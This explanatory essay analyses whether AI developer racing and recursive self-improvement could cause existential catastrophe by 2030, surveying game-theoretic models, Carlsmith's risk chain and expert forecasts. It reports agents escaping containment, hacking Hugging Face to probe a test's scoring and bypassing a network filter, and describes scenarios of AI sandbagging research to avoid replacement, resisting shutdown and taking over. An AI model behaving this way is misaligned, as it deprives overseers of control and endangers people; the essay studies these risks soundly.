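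On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI were among the leaders who voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools a slowdown would require. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established companies.

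Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he also said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. President Trump said the only control AI needed was a smart president. As both theories predict, an agreement among several companies achieves little if one leading company refuses to join. Companies that publicly support a slowdown also give up nothing until they have to slow down.

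Six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still make development safer at a given speed. In Gan's calculation, raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% at every company cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule.

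METR reported in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but much of the work it assessed came before the essay by Amodei, the company's chief executive, so the report can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. In his response, printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish described outside evaluators based inside the company as part of its commitment to pacing, and promised new safety and security measures. Such evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving, but they don't limit its pace.

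Anthropic's planned share sale could give it another reason to hurry. Investors can pressure even a company without rivals to move quickly, so haste alone doesn't prove that developers are racing each other.

The leading companies were much the same in September as in February, but their behaviour changed a great deal, so the number of developers can't explain the change. New abilities, serious incidents and public alarm are more likely causes, but they all arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Better evidence would come from comparing how the same company handled similar dangers when its rivals were close behind and when they were far behind.

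### Races between states

Governments can push developers to hurry too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers for a country that races to build superintelligence. A rival might build it first, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of the AI. They expect a race to divert time and money from safety research and to make it harder for rivals to cooperate on that research.

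They also think the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, as in the unilateralist's curse. Their evidence that careless developers exist is that people who dismissed safety concerns ran several projects in the 2020 survey of AGI projects. This evidence is weak because the survey also counted small academic projects that were unlikely to succeed.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is not even in a country's own interest. It starts from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then lowers two of them.

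| One country's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

With the original payoffs, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both countries race, because a race between them makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including nuclear war. They also lower the payoff of racing alone, because the winner may not dominate the loser, which could steal the leading model or sabotage the project that built it.

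Even with the lower payoffs, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing therefore depends on their further claim that racing provokes the rival. If we take the numbers literally, holding back is better only if racing makes the rival more than 1.5 times as likely to race. For example, if the rival would race 30% of the time anyway, racing would have to raise that to more than 45%. But the two authors caution that only the order of the payoffs matters, and they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

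Some doubt that China is racing, because skilled researchers still move between countries, many leading models have public weights, and governments invest relatively little in the most advanced systems. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, disagrees. It argues that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, and points to the more than $53 billion that Alibaba announced alongside its plan for superintelligence. One company's investment doesn't show what the Chinese government intends, but American officials might still respond to it.

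Another argument for racing is that a lead gives developers time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make superintelligence safe. The race model, in which a leader takes more precautions when its lead is bigger, partly supports him. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might go to war before the United States got that far, and that the current American government has shown little interest in using a lead to improve safety.

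Supporters of racing also argue that researchers need advanced AI to learn how to make it safe, so slower progress would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a test finds one.

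*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad a catastrophe has to be before states prefer to pause. In a simplified version of its model, two equal states each have a half chance of winning if they make the same choice, but a state that races always beats one that pauses. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 0.5, so pausing is better once C is above about 2.3. If the rival races, racing is better, because pausing leaves the danger in place and gives up any chance of winning.

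In this version, even states that fear a catastrophe far more than they want to win will pause only if they trust each other. In the full model, a state that pauses can still sometimes win, so if a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing can be the better choice whatever the rival does.

Dung co-wrote all three papers, so they are better read as one developing argument than as three independent findings. They also concern two states, so they are evidence about how the intensity of a rivalry affects safety rather than how the number of developers does.

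### One project or several

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging projects to merge to reduce racing. In their model, a lone team takes full precautions because the model assumes that rivalry is the only reason to be careless. A real monopoly could still misjudge the danger, as the single developer in the unilateralist example does 16% of the time.

*Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the drawbacks of a merger. A single project concentrates power and escapes much outside scrutiny, including the checks that several projects can place on one another. Rivals have the expertise to dispute a developer's safety claims, and employees who object to its decisions can work elsewhere. If only one project existed, almost everyone able to judge its work might work for it. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that an American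 monopoly could help would-be dictators inside the United States.

A permanent seizure of power by a small group could itself be an existential catastrophe, so merging projects might lower one existential risk while raising another. Suppose, using invented figures, that merging five projects cut the chance that a success ends in loss of control from 10% to 5%, but raised the chance that somebody uses the AI to seize permanent power from 1% to 7%. The total risk would rise from 11% to 12%. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

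A merger in the West would also leave the rivalry with China in place. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win the race to AGI. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that racing provokes rivals, such a programme could lead China to start racing too.

Developers could also reduce the rivalry without merging, by sharing their findings. In Gan's model, companies that publish every finding immediately slow down to the pace a common rule would set, because none can get ahead and each bears all the danger its research adds. Real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. Sharing also creates a risk in Burtsev's model, where several developers can together reach a self-sustaining research loop even if none could do so alone.

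A shared limit on the speed of AI development would let several projects continue while reducing what each could gain by neglecting safety. Each developer would need a way to check that the others were obeying the limit, and it would have to cover every developer close enough to the lead to win the race.

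## What must happen between self-improving AI and catastrophe

If a developer reached a self-sustaining loop, five more things would have to happen before it ended in an existential catastrophe:

1. The loop produces AI far beyond human ability.
2. That AI has aims that conflict with human survival or human control.
3. It gets the opportunity to act on those aims.
4. People, and any AI working for them, fail to stop it.
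5. The outcome is permanent.

The chance that a success is catastrophic, the last number in the hazard formula, is the product of the chances of these steps, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. Competition can raise several of these chances at once by making developers hurry.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that certain AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do.

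| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look worth deploying | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
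| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His earlier low and high values for the premises had given totals from about 1% to about 40%, so the 5% estimate is best read as one careful person's judgement in 2021.

If AI began improving itself in a self-sustaining loop, Carlsmith's first premise would almost certainly hold, and his second probably would too. His probabilities for the other four multiply to about 10%. But his estimate covers the period up to 2070, and he paid less attention than other writers to very fast progress. He was optimistic partly because he expected weaker systems to cause visible trouble first, so that people could respond. A fast loop would give people less time to do so, but a 2030 deadline also makes it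 harder for all the steps to happen in time.

### Whether a long chain biases the answer

Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple stage fallacy" because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the answer whatever the subject. If five steps each really have a 95% chance, the whole chain has a 77% chance. Someone who never goes above 80% for a step would get at most 33%. With ten steps, the figures would be 60% and 11%.

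Carlsmith acknowledges this danger and two others. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. If AI has already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, for example, then safety is probably difficult and developers are probably careless, which makes total defeat more likely than it seems today. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product of their probabilities is a lower bound. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

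He replies that estimating the conclusion directly has its own bias, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. As a check, he reduced the six premises to three and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. This check is only weak reassurance, since he had become used to his earlier numbers.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also used three steps. His probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% multiply to 77%, and he thought even that was too low. Carlsmith's three steps gave 4.6%, so the number of steps explains little of the disagreement. They differ most on the last step, whether dangerous systems would disempower humanity once deployed. Carlsmith gives this 20% and Soares 95%, partly because Soares expects society to respond badly even to clear warnings. They also disagree widely on whether safe systems are much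 harder to build than dangerous ones that look worth deploying, which Carlsmith puts at 35% and Soares at 95%.

Survival can also be written as a chain. It might require a reliable safety method, a leading developer that uses it, and rivals that either use it or stop. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the chance of survival is 51%. Here, the same reluctance to give high probabilities makes catastrophe look more likely. Anyone who estimates the risk with one chain should try the other and explain any large difference.

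### Whether a loop leads to superintelligence

Human ability is unlikely to be the limit of what is possible. Carlsmith points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run billions of cycles, and that a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from matching the best human researchers in August 2027 to far surpassing people at every cognitive task in December.

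The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that compares AI to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they don't expect RSI to lead to superintelligence because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They predict, for example, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, because much of what decides an election is unpredictable and teams with simple software can already use most of the available information.

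This is a good argument that AI won't be able to do everything, but a weaker argument that it won't be dangerous. Carlsmith's chain requires AI to surpass humans only at some tasks that bring power, and extra thinking may help much more with hacking or weapons design than with elections. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought in 2025 that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. A working self-improvement loop would disprove that, but not their claim about outside limits.

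### Whether an AI would build its own successor

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, raises a different doubt. If powerful AI threatens people because its aims may differ from theirs, then a more powerful successor threatens the AI that builds it for the same reason. (Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would behave.)

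Copying the original's goal into the successor may not help. If an AI's goal counts only the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same goal would be a stronger competitor for metal. Even if the two shared a single goal, training might teach them to value different things. One might learn to value bending wire because that earned it rewards, while its successor learned to value casting metal. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests with keys, in a training environment where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest.

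Whether an AI would stop depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving AI, recognising the danger from a successor, and aligning a successor with its own aims. Salib considers all six orders. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest and alignment hardest. In that case, an AI would see the danger before it could build a successor, and then wait until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, if the AIs can influence it. An AI that learned alignment first could improve itself at once. But that order is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI, in which case people would probably have solved alignment too.

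Salib's argument has important exceptions, some of which he notes himself. An AI tool with no model of its own goals would have no reason to refuse. People could also keep improving AI without its cooperation. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research under human supervision, so current models evidently do a lot of this work when asked. Salib is writing about systems that have stable aims and can improve themselves, so this doesn't refute him, but the self-improvement loop may start with other systems.

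The refusal might also be temporary. In *AI 2027*, an AI with the motive Salib describes deliberately underperforms on research that would lead to its replacement, while it works out how to make a successor loyal to itself. Hundreds of thousands of fast copies might solve that problem much sooner than people could. An AI that refused in order to protect its own aims would also already have aims that its developers had not chosen, which is the next condition for a catastrophe.

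### Where harmful aims could come from

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that harmful aims are almost certain with current methods. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims directly, and many different sets of aims could produce that behaviour. Evolution selected people for having offspring, for example, but they ended up liking sweet food and then invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI whose aims similarly differed from what its developers intended would have no particular reason to keep people alive, and it could use the land and energy they need.

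*AI 2027* describes how this could happen in a company. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and where answers are hard to check, it can't distinguish honest claims from ones that only look honest. In the scenario, the AI comes to value success and progress, and treats the company's rules as an annoying constraint. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals might seek power.

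In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to recent theorems that formalize that last idea. He concentrates on one model by Soares and coauthors and another by Alexander Turner and colleagues. If the challenges succeed, the theorems can't establish that AI will try to disempower humanity, although the informal argument might still be right.

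Carlsmith doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty for a more practical reason. A system can be safe without perfect aims as long as it avoids seeking power in the situations it actually meets, and training strongly against visible power-seeking might achieve a lot. Such training could also teach a system to hide its aims, but only if the system cares about the long term and can deceive its developers undetected. Carlsmith wasn't sure how common that combination would be. There is strong evidence that training can produce unintended aims, but the claim that those aims will nearly always be lethal depends much more on how systems far more advanced than today's would behave.

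### Whether it would have an opportunity

An AI with harmful aims can do little if people restrict its access to computers, money and weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, which gives companies and governments many chances to intervene. They think people can control AI without aligning it or making a scientific breakthrough, for instance by limiting its permissions and monitoring its actions. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such control is enough.

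The distinction between development and deployment is less helpful than usual for recursive self-improvement. An AI that does a company's research has to work with the company's code, its chips and the training of the next model, so it has an opportunity to cause harm before any customer uses it. Developers could divide the work among separate systems and check each one, but every check slows down the research that self-improvement is meant to speed up.

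The 2026 incidents are the best available evidence on this step. METR found that hundreds of OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to isolate, exchanged messages and joined in breaking into Hugging Face during July's hacking test. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

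These incidents show that containment can fail at leading companies, through human error and persistent attempts by the AI. Detection was also slow. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers about a week after the break-in ended, and some of the Anthropic breaches happened in April but became public only at the end of July. Still, people found out, stopped the agents involved and paused some of the training.

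The evidence about the agents' aims is less alarming. METR concluded that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. That fits the idea that training can teach AI to treat limits as obstacles to a good score. The attack doesn't require any wish to rule people or keep running after the test, and the agents' assigned task was to hack.

An AI attempting a takeover would need a longer-term goal, such as keeping hidden copies of itself running or making it harder for its developer to shut it down, so that it could gain more power later. Breaking into another company's computers to do well on a test isn't evidence that an AI has such a goal, but it doesn't show that the AI's aims are harmless either, because one waiting for a better opportunity might do the same.

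### Whether people could stop it

Carlsmith points out that a power-seeking AI, unlike nuclear contamination, would work against the people trying to contain it. It might also behave well until it was strong enough to defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the first attempt to align a superintelligence has to work, because a failure could leave nobody to try again. Engineers usually learn from disasters, but here they would have to learn everything they needed from weaker systems.

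Defenders would improve too, however. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues this about the ending of the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI kills people with biological weapons. If medicine had cured cancer and ageing by January 2029 and progress kept accelerating, people in mid-2030 ought to have wearable devices that could make and inject a treatment as soon as an infection began. New manufacturing techniques could let communities make many more such products themselves, without global supply chains. The essay lists mosquito-sized killer drones and "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, as threats this argument doesn't cover.

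The reply is persuasive if many independent groups have strong AI and use it for defence. It is weaker if one AI is far ahead, or if the defenders depend on the system they need protection from. In *AI 2027*, the hostile AI handles its own company's cybersecurity, and the weaker models monitoring it can't fully understand its work. Defence depends on how much trustworthy AI people control when they need it. A fast self-improvement loop could widen the gap between the best AI and everything available to check it.

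### Whether the outcome would be permanent

Losing control of AI, unlike extinction, might be reversible. People could regain control if the AI depended on them to run power stations and repair chips, if rival AIs weakened each other, or if the AI's copies were few enough to find. Carlsmith also considers arrangements in which people share power with AI they can't remove. He doubts these arrangements would last, because an AI with long-term aims could keep looking for ways to increase its share.

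AI has several advantages in holding on to power. It doesn't age, it can keep backups, and it could design robots to replace the workers it needs. Carlsmith suggests that if enough copies existed, destroying them might require shutting down the internet or all existing computers.

Permanent disempowerment would also have to be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives this a 95% probability, the highest in his chain, although he says he hasn't thought about it very much. The remaining 5% allows for AI that takes control against people's wishes but creates a good future anyway. Under the definition used here, that outcome would still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose its ability to shape its future.

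### How long the steps would take

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no date, because Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome of building superintelligence is easier to predict than its timing. Their argument could be entirely right even if AI can't cause an existential catastrophe this decade.

*AI 2027* puts the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August 2027. People probably have their last chance to keep control about four months later, in December. In the section "2030: Takeover", the AI kills humanity in mid-2030, about 34 months after the SAR arrives. By then, it has persuaded governments to trust it, entered the military and built a large robot economy.

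The table shows how late an SAR could arrive for each event to happen by the end of 2030.

| Delay after the SAR | Latest date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Loss of control after 4 months | End of August 2030 |
| Loss of control after 20 months, five times as long | End of April 2029 |
| Extinction after 34 months | End of February 2028 |
| Either event after 10 years | End of 2020 |

The 20-month row reflects the uncertainty of the scenario's authors, who thought AI might go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything up to five times faster or slower than in the scenario. If loss of control came a few months after an SAR, it could still happen this decade with an SAR arriving during much of the time that remains. Extinction this decade by the scenario's route would require an SAR within about 15 months from now.

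*AI 2027* assumes that a robot economy could double in about a year without human workers, compared with about 20 years for today's world economy. The supporting comparison is a car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. At that rate, a robot economy that started at 1% of the size of the human one would need 6.6 doublings, or more than six years, to match it. The scenario shortens this by having governments convert existing factories, as they did in the Second World War. Factory owners and officials would have to cooperate, which makes much of the timetable dependent on persuasion and politics as well as engineering.

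Others expect each stage to take much longer. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates new methods, useful products, early adoption and the wider adaptation of society. He expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades because each stage has its own speed limit. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, he doesn't think recursive self-improvement would be an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

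The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a scenario with similar delays. Companies in it need years to fit AI into complex work, because they have to customise the systems, review their security and train staff. Physical experiments add further delays. An AI might design a drug or a robot in an hour, but growing cells and building and testing machines still take time.

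The AI Futures Project disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that strict speed limits apply. Its case is strongest where an AI doesn't need institutions to change. Someone using AI to release a pathogen wouldn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt it, and an AI that copied itself onto stolen computers wouldn't need an organization to buy them. The slower accounts are more convincing about how long it would take to build an economy that can run without people. An AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to wait for such an economy before killing the people who maintain its power supply, since their deaths could shut it down too.

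Loss of control could therefore happen much faster than extinction, and it is the more plausible form of catastrophe for this decade. It is also harder to recognise. If an AI secretly became unstoppable in 2029, people might still see only rapid economic growth at the end of 2030.

### Catastrophe without a self-sustaining loop

AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without improving itself. For example, people could deliberately use it to make biological or chemical weapons or to attack essential infrastructure. Salib counts such misuse among the serious risks that would remain even if AI never improved itself. The risk of misuse depends on how many people both intend harm and have access to a capable model, and there may be far more of them than developers attempting RSI. Better defences against disease would reduce this risk whether or not anyone achieved RSI.

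A misuse catastrophe is existential only if it kills everyone or prevents any lasting recovery. Most attacks would leave survivors who could rebuild, so a high chance of a deadly attack does not imply a high chance of existential catastrophe.

Humanity could also lose control gradually. Companies might let AI make more of their decisions because firms that rely on people are slower, and governments might do the same. Each step could be voluntary and useful, without any AI planning a takeover. Eventually people might no longer understand the systems that run their economy, or have enough influence to change them. Slow adoption makes this less likely by 2030, and even a society that depends heavily on AI may still be able to reverse course, though with great difficulty.

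Misuse and gradual loss of control add to the total risk from AI, but the argument from the number of attempts does not cover them. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic has a reason to restrict dangerous models even if no developer ever reaches a self-sustaining loop. Gradual loss of control depends on how much authority people give to AI, and that authority could keep growing even if only one company made AI.

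## Estimating the risk to the end of 2030

One calculation can combine the three parts of the argument. Its inputs are invented, so the result is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the leading developers together start self-sustaining loops at a rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average, and each of 20 followers does so at a rate of 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. Suppose also that one loop in ten causes an existential catastrophe before the end of 2030.

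- The followers together start 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 loops a year.
- All the developers together start 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 loops a year.
- The hazard is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, or 3% a year.
- Over four years the hazards add up to 0.12, so the cumulative risk is 1 − exp(−0.12) = 11.3%.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Loops a year | Catastrophic share | Yearly hazard | Four-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
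| None | 0.3 | 10% | 3% | 1 − exp(−0.12) = 11.3% |
| 40 followers instead of 20 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 10% | 4% | 1 − exp(−0.16) = 14.8% |
| Leaders' rate doubled | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 1 − exp(−0.20) = 18.1% |
| Lower catastrophic share | 0.3 | 1% | 0.3% | 1 − exp(−0.012) = 1.2% |
| Higher catastrophic share | 0.3 | 50% | 15% | 1 − exp(−0.60) = 45.1% |

Every percentage in the last column depends on the chosen figures, as does the ranking of leaders above followers. If each follower's rate were 0.0005 instead of 0.005, doubling the number of followers would raise the risk only from 8.1% to 8.4%. Whatever the figures, as long as the risk is small, it is proportional to the catastrophic share, and well-informed people disagree about that share by a factor of 50 or more.

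The rates are also higher than they look, since 0.3 loops a year implies a 70% chance of at least one self-sustaining loop by the end of 2030. Ege Erdil, the sceptical Google DeepMind researcher, puts the chance of something similar within three years at 10–20%. If the chance of a loop by the end of 2030 were 15%, and one in ten loops still led to catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be about 1.6%.

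The risk also depends on timing, because a loop that starts in December 2030 has almost no time to cause a catastrophe that year. If one loop in ten eventually causes a catastrophe, always 20 months after it starts, only loops that start in the first 28 months count, and the risk falls from 11.3% to 6.8%. With a delay of 34 months, the gap in *AI 2027* between its superhuman AI researcher and extinction, the risk falls to 3.4%.

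### Uncertain numbers and linked attempts

Nobody knows how many followers there are, but this uncertainty affects the estimate mainly through the average number. A 90% chance of 10 followers and a 10% chance of 110 still averages 20, and the risk is 11.2%, almost the same as before. If 5, 20 and 80 followers are equally likely, the average rises to 35 and the risk to 13.8%. Uncertainty about the catastrophic share also matters mainly through the average. Someone who finds shares of 1%, 10% and 50% equally plausible should put the risk at 19%, not the 11% given by the middle value.

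Attempts can be linked in two ways. They may share an obstacle, such as the earlier example's 50% chance that no current method can work. If some current method can work, all the rates are doubled to keep the average the same. Loops may also share a danger, modeled here as a 10% chance that current methods make every loop catastrophic and a 90% chance that they make none catastrophic.

| How attempts are linked | Risk with 20 followers | Risk with 40 followers |
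|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 11.3% | 14.8% |
| Shared obstacle | 10.7% | 13.7% |
| Shared danger | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Both | 4.5% | 4.8% |

A shared danger affects the estimate more than a shared obstacle does. If every loop has the same flaw or none does, further loops only repeat the outcome of the first, and the risk can't exceed 10% however many developers there are. The estimate is also 7.0% if the first loop always either causes a catastrophe or blocks later attempts. When both the danger and the obstacle are shared, 20 more followers add about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 3.5 points when attempts are independent. Real developers probably fall between these two cases, since they use similar training methods but differ in how carefully they work.

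### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Published forecasts are a check on these invented figures only if they concern the same event and date. The most careful forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on various risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-term questions.

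Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, and later debated with members of the other group. They typically spent dozens of hours on this work, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to study biological risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, explains that good written arguments could win prizes. For dates after 2030, the institute also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring.

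Tournament participants gave separate forecasts for a catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and for extinction, which included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the medians.

| Outcome | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 12% |
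| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 3% |

The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, and the AI experts' was one in 5,000. Individual answers varied widely. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a member of the research team said that the highest first-stage answer from a superforecaster was 21.9%. The lowest was exactly zero, a degree of certainty that can't be justified.

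These figures also show why a forecast for 2100 can't simply be scaled down. Spreading the experts' 3% evenly over the 78 years from late 2022 would give about 0.3% by the end of 2030, which is 16 times their actual estimate.

### Why the two groups did not converge

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce a consensus. After four months, neither group had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. People most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

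Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, had a different impression. His account fits the suspicion in *Is it so much to ask* that people with very low estimates don't understand the problem of aligning AI, though the paper admits that this suspicion may be biased.

Some of the disagreement was practical. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them all. Others replied that an AI might improve itself until it could kill everyone, and would need to succeed only once. The sceptics' argument is good evidence against extinction by 2030, but only weak evidence against a permanent loss of control, which could leave those people alive.

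The forecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower risks. The median estimate for extinction by 2030 was 0.02% among all AI experts and 0.0003% among the top-scoring fifth, though that was only five people. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters did well mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

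Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. We therefore can't tell from these results which group to trust about extinction.

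Underestimating AI also doesn't fully explain the low risk figures. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If all the extinction risk came from worlds with AGI, raising both chances to 50% would raise the extinction figures to about 0.005% and 0.1%. This estimate is crude, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly and an earlier AGI would have more time to do harm. But it suggests that most participants also thought extinction unlikely within a few years of AGI.

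### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a newer panel in May and June 2026, after years of faster progress. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rapid progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

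The panel's odds of rapid progress are not sound weights for averaging the two figures. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, respondents predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, which is not the same as its probability. Whatever the weights, the average lies between 0.08% and 1%. Even 1% is far below the 11% in the illustration, though the 1% leaves out a loss of control that kills few people.

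The median is a poor summary of what any one expert thinks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Much higher estimates for 2030 are usually for much smaller harms. In June 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland published a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that for 18 of 24 types of risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% if nothing changes. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) highlighted a one-in-five chance in the category that covers dangerous weapons and mass harm.

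The survey counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also a $100 billion financial loss, or what IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes as civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Humanity could recover from a $100 billion loss within months. The probabilities also look high when combined. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. By contrast, the median expert on the institute's panel put the chance of AI causing 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 at only 62%.

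### What Metaculus users predict

Metaculus has several questions about extinction, but the ones with public forecasts available here don't end in 2030. In October 2025, 142 users put the chance at 2% on will_aldred's (2024) question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* If we assume that AGI arrives at the end of 2028 and that the 2% is spread evenly over the following five years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 is 0.8%. If AGI arrives after 2030, the forecast can't be used to estimate the risk this decade.

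Two other Metaculus questions can be combined to estimate the risk by late 2032. On *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), users put a quarter of the probability before November 2032 and three-quarters before 2101, which implies that about a third of this century's risk falls before late 2032. On *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, the median answer in January 2025 was 1%, but the mean was 19.1%, because a few of the 44 users gave very high answers. A third of the median is 0.3%, and a third of the mean is 6.4%, about twenty times as high.

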